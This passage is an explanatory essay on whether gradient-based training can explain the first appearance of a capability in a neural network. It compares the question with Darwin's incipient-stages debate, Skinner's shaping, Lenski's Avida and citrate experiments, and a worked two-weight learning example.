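# Whether gradient-based training can produce the first instance of a new capability

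## Why a first instance is hard to explain by selection

Engineers use gradient-based training to produce nearly all modern neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the network's score on a set of examples. Networks have learned to do arithmetic and write computer programs this way, although nobody wrote down for them how to do either.

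Gradient-based training can clearly improve an ability that a network already has. It is less clear whether it can explain the first appearance of one, because the score depends only on what the network does, and an ability that the network lacks has no effect on it. Biologists faced the same difficulty with natural selection in the nineteenth century, as did psychologists with learning by reward in the twentieth. Selection, in all these fields, is any process that keeps or multiplies existing variants according to their effects. A capability is any kind of task that a system solves well above chance. Its first instance is the first time it is present at all, before anything could have selected for it. The term applies equally to an animal's trait or a piece of behaviour.

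### How gradient-based training works

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights and the network's fixed layout together determine its output for any input. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise at the correct next token, where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The surprise is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave 1/100.

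Nudge one weight and the loss usually moves a little. The gradient is the list of how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, with one entry per weight. Suppose that raising some weight by 0.001 would take the loss from 2.300 to 2.298. The entry for that weight is then −0.002 divided by 0.001, or −2. Training steps against the gradient:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient entry)

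The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. If it is 0.01, the weight in the example rises by 0.02. The training program applies the same rule to all the weights at once, then computes a new gradient on new examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. A weight whose gradient entry is zero does not change. The gradient also describes only the effects of tiny changes, so if the loss is flat between the current weights and a distant, much better arrangement, the gradient does not point toward it.

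Training software normally starts by filling the weights with small random numbers and shuffling the examples into a random order. The seed is the number that determines these random choices. A researcher can repeat a run several times, changing only the seed, to find out how much the result depended on chance. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment of training. After a capability has appeared, a researcher can go back through a series of checkpoints to look for when it first appeared.

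### The argument

With these terms the difficulty fits into three lines:

1. Training strengthens what lowers the loss, and that is all it does.
2. A capability that is absent lowers no loss.
3. So training cannot explain the first instance of a capability. At most it can strengthen a capability that something else has brought about.

The theory of natural selection has an exact version of this problem. Frank (2014), in *The Inductive Theory of Natural Selection*, writes the basic rule as *q*′ = *q* × *w*, where *q* is a type's share of the population, *w* is its reproductive success divided by the population's average, and *q*′ is its share after selection. A type that makes up one in a thousand and has twice the average success rises to two in a thousand. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, however large its advantage would have been. Frank calls the origin of variation perhaps the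 greatest criticism of the idea that selection alone is a creative force, but sets it aside because new traits originate mostly through other forces.

The argument's first line is weak when applied to gradient-based training. The gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight moved slightly, whereas "strengthens what lowers the loss" suggests that training enlarges useful parts that already exist. To reach the conclusion for networks, the argument's second line must be replaced with the stronger claim that, while the capability is absent, no tiny change that brings the network nearer to it lowers the loss. This may be true of some capabilities but not others, so it has to be checked case by case. Even where it is true, training might still move the network towards the capability as a side effect of some unrelated improvement. Darwin relied mainly on this possibility when he first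 faced the argument.

### Incipient stages

St George Jackson Mivart, a biologist who came to oppose natural selection, published *On the Genesis of Species* in 1871. He granted that selection can preserve and enlarge a structure once it is big enough to be useful, but he doubted that selection could explain the "incipient stages" before that point. Baleen, the fringe of horny plates that some whales use to strain small prey from the water, is useful only once it reaches a certain size, and Mivart asked what could have favoured its first traces. He raised the same doubt about flatfish, in which one eye moves to the other side of the head. He thought that moving the eye a small part of the way would not help the fish and would more likely harm it.

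Darwin replied at length in the sixth edition of *Origin of Species* (1872), where he singled out the incipient stages as the one new point that had struck many readers. He answered some of Mivart's cases easily. A giraffe's ancestor that could reach an inch or two above the others would often have survived a drought because of it. Every increment helps, which is the simplest form of partial credit, a gain for having only part of what the full trait or capability needs.

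Baleen was harder to explain, since a few stubs of horn strain nothing, so Darwin looked to ducks and geese. The shoveller duck has a comb of 188 thin plates along each side of its upper beak and feeds by sifting mud and water. The common duck has about 50 much coarser plates on each side and also sifts, though less well. The common goose has about 27, which end in tooth-like knobs, and it uses its beak to tear grass, not to sift. A bird with a goose's beak would thus have had plates for tearing grass, and small changes could have adapted them for sifting. The goose's plates are a precursor, a simpler trait that is useful by itself and from which the later trait can be built.

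Darwin claimed only that a finely graded route, with each step useful to the animal that had it, was not incredible. He did not claim that the ancestors of whales had beaks like ducks. His argument shows that such a route is possible, which is enough to answer anyone who holds that there could be none, but it is not evidence that whales took this one.

Darwin conceded more about insects that look like leaves or twigs. Mivart had argued that tiny variations go in all directions and would cancel one another long before any resemblance was strong enough for selection to act on. Darwin answered that the insects must already have looked a little like some common object by accident, and that selection then improved the resemblance. He wrote that "some rude resemblance is necessary for the first start", and he thought this explained why larger animals rarely resemble particular objects and mostly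 match only the colour of the surface around them. Darwin also allowed that many useful structures never arise because the steps towards them would bring no advantage. He thought, for example, that seals on oceanic islands would not find the conditions for a gradual return to life on land. This concession strengthens his reply, because an appeal to useful intermediate steps would explain very little if it could account for any outcome.

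Hugo de Vries, the geneticist who introduced the modern use of the word "mutation", wrote in 1906 that natural selection "is only a sieve, and not a force of nature", and that it acts only after the step has happened. He is associated with the slogan that selection explains the survival of the fittest but not their arrival. Godfrey-Smith (2013), in *Philosophy of Biology*, cites him as an early example of the view that Darwin had discovered a purely negative factor. In a 1932 passage that Frank quotes, J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics, agrees with the critics that no new character appears as a result of selection, except that selection can bring about novelty by combining characters that used to be rare.

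### Skinner's version

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner met this problem in his laboratory work on what he called operant conditioning, in which an action becomes more frequent because a reinforcer, such as food, has followed it. No reinforcer can follow an action that has never occurred, so, as Skinner wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, Chapter 9 (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2019), "we must wait for behavior to appear before we can reinforce it." He called this difficulty the "problem of the first instance" in *Cumulative Record*, Chapter 52 (B. F. Skinner Foundation).

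Part of Skinner's solution was imitation. Evolution has equipped some animals to copy what others do, and an animal that copies a successful neighbour performs the action for the first time when reinforcement is likely to follow. Skinner said that imitation "primes" the behaviour. He rightly claimed that this was only a partial solution, since some animal must have performed the action before others could copy it.

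His practical answer was shaping by successive approximations. To get a pigeon to peck at a small disc, a trainer first gives it grain for turning towards the disc, rather than waiting for a peck. Once the bird turns often, the trainer gives grain only when it steps closer, and keeps raising the standard until its beak touches the disc. This works because behaviour varies around what the animal currently does, so by the time the trainer sets a new standard, the bird already meets it occasionally.

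Shaping resembles Darwin's graded series of beaks, except that the trainer has the target in mind from the beginning and chooses the intermediate standards to reach it. No one chooses such standards in natural selection or in training on a fixed loss, so any partial credit comes from the environment or the task itself. A designer can build shaping into a training run by scoring intermediate steps, but then the designer's choices are part of the explanation.

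### Individuals and types

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection explains why any individual organism has the traits it has. This sounds like de Vries's question but is mostly a different one. Elliott Sober argued in 1984 that selection does not explain this. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2019) offers an everyday parallel. If a woman picks only blue-eyed partners, her picking helps explain why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, one of those partners, has blue eyes rather than brown.

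*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) sets out Sober's example step by step, using a small family tree of organisms with one parent each. Selection favours trait G over trait B. Organism 3 has two offspring, organisms 4 and 5, and both have G. Organism 2 has no offspring. Why does organism 4 have G rather than B? Suppose selection had gone the other way. Either organism 3 would have failed to reproduce, and organism 4 would never have existed, or organism 3 would have reproduced anyway, and organism 4 would still have had G. In neither case does organism 4 have B. Sober concludes that selection explains which individuals exist, but not why one of them has this trait rather than another.

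Birch finds the test behind this too strict. He imagines a dark moth with dark parents, living where selection against pale moths is so severe that pale parents would have died before breeding. It is then false that this moth would have been pale if its parents had been, because it would not have existed. By Sober's test, the parents' genes would not help explain the offspring's colour, which is absurd. The objection looks sound to that extent. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, adds that both camps need to explain what makes an organism in an imagined history the same individual as an actual one, and that Sober's opponents mostly have not done so.

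The philosopher Karen Neander replied to Sober that selection is cumulative. By spreading one step, it makes the next more likely, so it helps produce traits that need many genes. This is true and important, but it is a better reply to de Vries than to Sober. Helgeson reports that the philosopher Denis Walsh complained that Neander had made a question about creation central to a debate that was never about it. Birch also notes that someone can hold Sober's view of individuals and still accept that selection explains why a *type* of trait arises in a population.

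The question about individuals hardly arises for neural networks. Helgeson observes that everyday claims such as "if I had trained harder, I might have finished the half-marathon" are unproblematic, because the imagined runner is continuous with an actual person up to the point where the two histories diverge. He sees a difficulty when generations lie in between. Ordinary gradient-based training has no generations, since it changes the weights of a single network that persists throughout. "With a different loss, this network would not have learned to add" is therefore the same kind of claim as the one about the half-marathon. Even if Sober's conclusion holds for organisms, it gives no reason to doubt this claim.

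The remaining question is how a type comes to exist, and *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the third chapter of Godfrey-Smith's book, has the clearest vocabulary for it. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants for granted and explains how common each one is. An origin explanation explains why there are any individuals of a kind at all. Nearly everyone agrees that selection plays a part in distribution explanations. De Vries's sieve is the claim that selection plays a part only in distribution explanations, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it is wrong.

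His example is the eye. Let X be a genetic background that has everything needed for an eye except one last mutation. Selection cannot produce that mutation. But if X is useful for some other reason, selection makes X common, which gives the mutation many more chances to occur. As an illustration, if the mutation happens in one birth in a million, the wait is about 100,000 generations when ten individuals with X are born per generation, and about one generation when a million are.

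The gain in this example depends on the absolute number of X carriers, so selection helps by multiplying them, which the image of a sieve leaves out. X spread because of what it did at the time, so it counts as a precursor only in hindsight. If a trait can arise in one change against any background, selection does not make its arrival more likely. Godfrey-Smith's answer to de Vries therefore covers complex traits with useful intermediates, and a critic who can show that the intermediates were useless can still object. Biologists can test this in organisms that reproduce fast enough, including digital ones.

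### Four ways to get a first instance

For any particular capability, then, four explanations of the first instance are on offer:

- Chance produced it, and training kept it.
- It was there at the start.
- Training favoured a precursor, and the precursor brought the capability within reach.
- The gradient pointed towards the capability before the capability existed.

Darwin attributed the first likeness between an insect and a twig to chance. In a network, chance can enter through the random initial weights, the order of the examples or the random sampling when the model generates text. If a capability first arises by chance, it should appear early in some runs and late or never in others, depending on the seed. Such variation is weak evidence on its own, however, because chance can also affect how soon training finds a path that it would have found anyway.

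Researchers can easily overlook a capability that was present at the start, because "the start" depends on which stage of training they are explaining. A network with random weights may already contain a faint version of the useful computation. More often, the capability comes from an earlier stage. A language model first learns to predict human text, which is full of worked examples, so like Skinner's imitator it has examples to copy before any later stage begins to reward results. The earlier stage then fully explains where the later one got the capability, but how the earlier stage produced it still needs explaining. Researchers can check directly whether the capability was already present by testing the checkpoint from which the stage in question began.

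A precursor leaves stronger evidence. It must be something simpler that lowers the loss by itself, as the plates in a goose's beak served to crop grass, and it must come before the full capability. The best test is to remove the gain from the precursor, keep the gain from the full capability, and see whether the capability still appears. Finding a simpler skill early in training and a harder one later shows only the order in which they appeared, and many pairs of unrelated skills would also show such an order.

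The gradient's direction can explain a first instance even if no part of the capability works yet. This explanation requires that, at some moment when the capability is absent, the gradient has nonzero entries that move the weights towards it. Researchers can compute whether this holds in a small network and sometimes estimate it in a large one. The explanation can also combine with the others. For example, a precursor may change the slopes around it, so that a gradient that was zero in the direction of the capability becomes nonzero.

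Darwin and Skinner had nothing like the gradient to appeal to. Blind selection acts on variants that arise without regard to their usefulness, so a genetic change can be tested only after some organism carries it. The training program has the formula for the whole network and works backwards through it, using backpropagation, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. This includes changes that no copy of the network has ever undergone, and a single pass covers every weight, even in a network with a billion of them. Selection also multiplies a variant's existing share of the population, so it cannot increase a share of zero, whereas training adds to each weight and can move it away from zero whenever its entry in the gradient is nonzero. A network with just two weights is enough to work out this difference in full.

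Selection in general is compatible with directed variation. Godfrey-Smith points out that neither Darwin's summary of the theory nor Richard Lewontin's later one requires new variants to be random. He treats how variation arises as one of several respects in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. By these standards, gradient-based training is much less Darwinian than the evolution of animals, because its variation is directed from the outset and it has no population in which a variant could spread.

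But the direction is reliable only for small steps. If a capability needs several parts at once and no part changes the loss without the others, every slope towards it can be zero, or so slight that random differences between batches of examples swamp it. Reinforcement learning loses more of the advantage. The model makes complete attempts at a task, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat what earned more. The program calculates the changes from the attempts the model happened to make. If every attempt fails and all failures earn the same reward, the rewards give no information about which changes would lead towards success, and the trainer has to wait for the behaviour to appear, as Skinner did.

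### First present and first shown

All four explanations concern when a capability was first present, but a test can only show when somebody first saw it, which can be much later. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts and a test allows ten attempts, the model will score zero in about 99 tests out of 100. If its success rate later rises to one in three, the same test will very probably show a success, which will look like a first instance although the model could do the task all along. Researchers who save a checkpoint every thousand steps also cannot place a capability's arrival more exactly than that. A model may also fail at a task when the question is worded one way but succeed when it is worded another way.

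Tests can also show a capability that a model lacks, because the model saw the answers during training or guessed well on a short test. This is one reason to require success well above chance. But when performance grows smoothly, the date of the first instance depends partly on the choice of threshold.

It helps with much of this to measure the probability the model gives to the right answer at each checkpoint, rather than only whether it answered correctly. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test with ten attempts will almost certainly record no successes at either checkpoint. But the surprise at the right answer (the negative natural log of its probability) falls from 13.8 to 6.9, and if answers of this kind occur in the training text, that fall contributes to the reduction in training loss. Training would then have been acting on the capability while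 every test result was still zero.

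## First instances in selection experiments with digital organisms and bacteria

It is hard to check in nature whether useful intermediates allow complex traits to evolve, because the intermediates usually died out long ago. The American biologist Richard Lenski and his collaborators have run two experiments that preserve a record of them. In one, the organisms are computer programs, and the researchers can trace every ancestor. In the other, the organisms are bacteria, and the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive.

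### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to trace the evolution of one complex ability, starting before any program had it. A program's genome is a circular sequence of instructions, each of which is one of 26 types. During copying, each instruction has a 0.25% chance of changing into a random different one. Each new genome also has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, so it averaged 0.225 mutations per copy.

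Every population began as 3,600 identical copies of this ancestor. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the rest did nothing. There was room for only 3,600 programs, so each new one replaced a neighbour or its own parent, and programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

A program runs faster if it gets more energy, and it can get extra energy by performing logic functions. It reads strings of 32 bits and outputs another. If the output is exactly right for one of nine logic functions, Avida multiplies the program's energy by a factor fixed for that function. The factor is 2 for the two simplest functions, NOT and NAND, and rises to 32 for the hardest, EQU. A program that performs both NAND (2) and AND (4) gets eight times the basic energy.

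EQU, short for "equals", compares two strings and returns a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic operation among the 26 instructions is nand, which returns 0 where both inputs are 1 and returns 1 everywhere else. A program has to build everything else from nands, and EQU takes at least five. Here is one way to do it, with strings of four bits instead of 32, X = 1100 and Y = 1010:

1. A = X nand Y = 0111
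2. B = X nand A = 1011
3. C = Y nand A = 1101
4. D = B nand C = 0110
5. D nand D = 1001

The program must also fetch the inputs, keep track of the intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. A program that gets 31 of the 32 bits right earns no reward for EQU, but some of the steps towards EQU are rewarded separately. Line 1 is the NAND function, which earns a factor of 2, and line 4 is XOR (a 1 wherever the inputs differ), which earns a factor of 16.

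The researchers then varied which functions earned energy:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The bottom row is strong evidence that the simpler functions were precursors, since EQU never appeared when they were not rewarded. A lack of attempts doesn't explain the failures, because these populations tried about 21.5 million different genomes each, against 12.2 million where all nine functions were rewarded. Their programs were smaller and reproduced faster. Fifty failures rule out a success rate close to 46%, but they do not prove that EQU could never arise this way, since a rate of 5% per population would still produce no successes in 50 populations about one time in 13.

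The middle row shows that no particular simpler function, or pair of them, was necessary for EQU to evolve. The parents of the first EQU programs could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, but each of these functions was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. The populations therefore reached EQU through different sets of simpler functions.

### The mutation that completed EQU

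In 19 of the 23 populations, the first program that performed EQU differed from its parent by one mutation. In the other four, it differed by two. Someone who saw only the parent and the offspring might conclude that EQU arose from one lucky mutation.

Lenski and colleagues examined the first program in one population that could perform EQU, which had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with a blank one, and in 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU. Eight of those 35 instructions came from the original ancestor. Mutations had introduced the other 27, 26 of them before any program in that line of descent could perform EQU. Of the 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions. Biologists call this co-option, in which a part that evolved for one function takes on another.

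The completing mutation therefore supplied one missing piece to a program that already had nearly all the others. It also broke the program's ability to perform AND, which reduced its reward by a factor of 4, but gaining EQU increased the reward by a factor of 32. Such losses were common. In 20 of the 23 populations, the completing mutation would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

In the closely studied population, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genome, and one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the first EQU program, and the program could no longer perform EQU. A process that accepted only improvements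 would have missed this route. It was open to the population because a poorly adapted program can still leave offspring before its line dies out. Across the 23 populations, the step just before EQU was harmful in five, and in three of those EQU depended on it.

The experiment supports the precursor explanation for EQU, with each mutation arising by chance. The simpler functions that came first depended more on chance, because no single mutation in the ancestor produces even NOT or NAND. A lineage had to accumulate several mutations before it was rewarded for any logic function. Selection for logic cannot have guided those mutations, although selection for faster copying was already acting.

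Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks selection could not build EQU even with such help. However, the researchers chose the rewards and made them larger for more difficult functions. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when useful intermediates exist, but not how often they exist elsewhere. Unlike Skinner when he shaped pigeons, they did not raise the standard as the programs improved.

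### Bacteria that began to grow on citrate

Lenski started his long-term experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from the same strain. Every day the laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, over 6.6 generations, before the glucose they feed on runs out. The liquid also contains citrate to bind metals, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. *E. coli* can use citrate when there is no oxygen, but not in well-aired flasks like these.

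*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one of the twelve populations eventually gained the ability to grow on citrate. Citrate users took over that flask after about 33,000 generations, and its total population grew several-fold. *The Birth of the New, the Rewiring of the Old*, by the science writer Carl Zimmer, describes how the team then thawed frozen ancestors of the bacteria, much as a researcher reloads a network's checkpoints, and fed them citrate. At around generation 31,000, a tiny fraction could already grow on it, very slowly. The trait had existed for some 2,000 generations, or about ten months, before citrate users took over.

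The genetic change was a rearrangement of existing parts. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. Whether a cell reads a gene depends largely on the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where reading begins. Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 bacteria from different times (*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, 2012). In all nine that could use citrate, and in none of the others, a segment of 2,933 DNA letters containing *citT* occurred at least twice in a row. The duplication had placed one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a nearby gene, *rnk*, which is active when oxygen is present. This is co-option again, since only the connection between the transporter gene and the promoter was new.

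To test this explanation, the team built the new connection into a bacterium from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. The altered bacterium could barely use it. After the glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing again, whereas the experiment moves its cultures every 24 hours. It still had a 1.0% advantage over its unaltered parent in competition. The first version of the trait was therefore very poor, and selection contributed much more to its later improvement than to its first appearance. Later bacteria carried more copies of the new connection, in one case nine in a row. When the researchers added many copies to the bacterium from generation 32,000, it grew about as well as citrate users from generation 33,000.

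### The replays

Blount and colleagues considered two explanations for why the trait took 31,000 generations to appear and why only one population gained it. The duplication might have been so rare that it could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Or earlier mutations in that one population might have made growth on citrate easier to evolve.

The researchers used frozen samples to rerun the evolution from different starting points. They took 270 clones, each grown from a single cell, from different generations of the population that had evolved citrate use. Thirteen of the clones gave rise to citrate users, 17 times in all, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. If citrate use had required only a rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, early clones should have produced it as often as late ones. Success also depended on ancestry. In the branch of the family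 tree where the trait had originally evolved, 8 of the 37 clones tested produced it, compared with 4 of 152 in two other branches that lived at the same time.

The researchers then put many copies of the *rnk*–*citT* connection into the original ancestor and into one bacterium from each of the three branches. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the one from the successful branch grew quickly and reliably, so the connection worked better with some earlier mutations than without them. Blount and colleagues call the evolution of such a genetic background "potentiation". They could not rule out that some earlier mutation had also made the DNA more prone to rearrangement. But the 19 new citrate users they examined had switched *citT* on in various ways, using several different promoters, which suggests that no single rearrangement had become especially likely.

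The replays show that the population's history mattered, but not that selection did, because a lineage also accumulates mutations that have no effect when they arise. The evidence for selection comes from an earlier mutation in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme that helps cells process their food. Quandt and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, traced part of the potentiation to this mutation. They argue that it improved growth on acetate and also prepared the cell to benefit from citrate. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, a later paper on the same population, explains that some of the bacteria had evolved early to feed on acetate that others released. If this account is right, the *gltA* mutation was a precursor, like the useful background in Godfrey-Smith's example of the eye.

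### The objection from faster experiments

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that Lenski's procedure caused the long wait. They grew *E. coli* in liquid where citrate was the only food, or where a little glucose or glycerol ran out overnight and left the cells with citrate for the rest of the week. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, the first after about 12 generations. Lenski's ancestral strain also evolved citrate use, in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks, though the ability remained weak. The mutations were of the same general type as in the long experiment. Bacteria with *citT* deleted never evolved the trait.

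They concluded that the trait was neither rare nor innovative and that no new genetic information had evolved. The deletion result shows that the transporter gene was already present and that the bacteria needed it, at least over the periods tested. But the ancestor could not grow on citrate in oxygen even with the gene, so the trait was a first instance if we count capabilities rather than genes.

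Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) supported Van Hofwegen and colleagues in a commentary, *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, and proposed how the trait could arise so fast. Crowded cultures run short of oxygen, so the cells probably already make a little of the transporter. A cell with an extra copy of the *citT* region would make slightly more and grow slightly better on citrate. Its descendants would multiply and gain further copies, making it more likely that a rearrangement would connect one of the copies to an active promoter. One strain from the fast experiments fits this sequence. It had about four copies of the region and grew weakly on citrate, but showed no sign of the new promoter that its descendants later acquired.

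On this account, daily transfers cut the process short. Extra copies burden the cells while they live on glucose, and cells lose them at a rate of about 1% per generation. If that rate applied to the citrate duplication, the losses would roughly cancel the 1.0% advantage that Blount and colleagues measured.

A rough calculation also supports a gradual route. Blount and colleagues estimated that the ancestor mutated to grow on citrate at a rate of no more than 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. A flask in the weekly experiments produced about 1.6 billion new cells a week, or 14 billion in nine weeks. If the trait arose in a single step at that rate, fewer than one flask in a hundred should have produced a citrate user, but half the flasks with Lenski's strain did. Either selection was already acting on something short of the full trait, or starvation changed the mutation rate.

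Blount and Lenski replied in an essay on Lenski's blog. According to Sandwalk (2016), a science blog that took their side, they disputed both the point about speed and the criticism of historical contingency, the idea that the outcome depended on the population's particular past. The replays support them on contingency. Daily dilution can explain a long wait, but it holds back early and late bacteria alike, so it cannot explain why only clones from generation 20,000 onwards succeeded. On speed, the new experiments show that the ancestor did not need thousands of generations of preparation if it had days at a time with little but citrate to live on. The population's history changed its chance of success under daily dilution, which gave little advantage to growth on citrate.

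Later papers differ on whether using citrate was beneficial without the earlier mutations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the first citrate mutation was slightly beneficial even in the original ancestor. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes access to citrate as harmful before the bacteria had adapted to acetate. Both papers treat competition as important. Early in the experiment, mutations with large benefits were common, and a bacterium with a tiny advantage from citrate would have lost out to bacteria that had them. As those mutations became rarer, weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. Critics still stress a peculiarity of Lenski's strain. When the transporter brings in citrate, it expels another useful compound, often succinate. A 2025 letter, *Evolutionary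 poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, points out that this strain needs an extra mutation to recover that compound, whereas another common laboratory strain does not.

### Selection before the first instance

Three of the four explanations each account for part of how citrate growth arose. The transporter gene was present from the beginning. Chance produced the duplication, and only one of the twelve populations had gained the trait after 30 years, which is the kind of variation between similar runs that chance predicts. The precursor is disputed. Lenski's side identifies it as earlier mutations such as the one in *gltA*, while the critics identify it as extra copies of *citT*. The critics' account gives selection a more direct role in the first instance, because in it selection favoured weak citrate growth from the start. In Lenski's account, selection favoured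 the earlier mutations for other benefits, and they later made citrate growth possible.

In both experiments, selection affected how common each genome was, but not which copying error came next. EQU evolved in 23 populations when simpler functions were also rewarded, and in none when only EQU was. The citrate experiments include no equivalent run, in which citrate use is beneficial but the earlier mutations are not, so how much selection contributed to the first citrate user remains uncertain. Selection can also remove a new capability after it first appears. Competition from more beneficial mutations probably eliminated early citrate users, and nobody knows how many times the trait arose and disappeared before generation 31,000.

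## A network with two weights that learns in a jump

In both of Lenski's experiments, each mutation had to arise by chance before selection could favour it. Gradient-based training calculates its changes, and we can work out by hand what difference this makes in networks with one, two or three weights. With two or more weights, performance can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, even though the weights follow the same smooth rule throughout.

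### One weight

The task is to multiply a number by *s*. The simplest network for this has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times its input. To keep the arithmetic short, let every input be 1, so that the output is *w* and the correct answer is *s*. The loss is half the squared error:

loss = ½(*s* − *w*)²

The gradient is −(*s* − *w*), and training steps against it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes gradient descent as a series of small steps along a continuous flow, with the learning rate as the length of time that each step covers. In the continuous version, the weight changes at the rate

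d*w*/d*t* = *s* − *w*

Let *s* be 1. A weight that starts at zero rises fastest at the start, at a rate of 1, because the error is largest then. It reaches half the target after about 0.7 units of time, or about 70 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The network could not multiply by *s* at all when training began, but the gradient still pointed towards that ability, because any small increase in *w* lowers the loss.

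### Two weights in a row

Now let the network multiply its input by *a* and then multiply the result by *b*. Its output is *ab*. It can compute nothing that the one-weight network could not, but it learns differently. The loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)², and the weights change at the rates

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)
d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. If *b* is tiny, a change in *a* hardly affects the output, so it hardly affects the loss.

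Write *w* for the product *ab*. By the product rule of calculus, d*w*/d*t* = (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *w*). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so *a*² + *b*² is 2*w* and

d*w*/d*t* = 2*w*(*s* − *w*)

A product of zero now stays at zero if both weights are zero. A small positive product grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches *s*, which gives an S-shaped curve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation. The time it takes to go from a product of *w*₀ to a product of *w*₁ is

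*t* = (1/2*s*) × ln[*w*₁(*s* − *w*₀) / (*w*₀(*s* − *w*₁))]

With *s* = 1 and both weights starting at 0.001, their product starts at 0.000001. It reaches one half at time ½ × ln(999,999), or about 6.9, which is about ten times as long as the one-weight network takes.

| Time | Output, one weight | Output, two weights | Loss, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |
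| 4 | 0.982 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.140 | 0.370 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

The output takes about 5.8 units of time to reach a tenth of the target, and only 2.2 more to reach nine tenths. A researcher who set the threshold for the capability at one tenth would date it to time 5.8, but nothing special happens at that moment. Throughout the plateau, the product multiplies by about 7.4 every unit of time, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. If both weights start at 0.000001 instead, the product reaches half the target at time 13.8, but the rise from one tenth to nine tenths still takes 2.2. Changing the starting weights therefore changes the length of the wait without affecting the steepness of the rise.

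A third weight makes the delay before the jump much longer. Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the product of the other two, so with equal weights d*a*/d*t* = *a*²(*s* − *a*³). If the weights start at 0.001, their initial rates of change are about one millionth. The output passes half the target at about time 1,000, and the rise from one tenth to nine tenths of the target takes only about two units of time. With a learning rate of 0.01, reaching half the target takes about 100,000 steps, compared with 690 for two weights and 70 for one. A fourth weight would increase the time to about 500,000, or 50 million steps.

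Circuits that need several parts at once are similarly difficult to train, because each part helps little while the others are weak. In the chain of weights, though, the slope only has to be nonzero for learning to happen, and even one millionth is enough if training runs long enough and nothing disturbs it.

### Leaving the saddle point

When both weights are exactly zero, both rates of change are zero and training never starts. This is a saddle point rather than a minimum, meaning that every slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.490 if both weights move to 0.1, but rises to about 0.510 if one moves to 0.1 and the other to −0.1.

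The sum and the difference of the weights show what happens nearby:

d(*a* + *b*)/d*t* = (*a* + *b*)(*s* − *ab*)
d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = −(*a* − *b*)(*s* − *ab*)

Near zero, the sum of the two weights grows exponentially and their difference shrinks exponentially. Training converges to the saddle point only if the sum is exactly zero, as with starting weights of 0.001 and −0.001. Random starting weights practically never sum to exactly zero.

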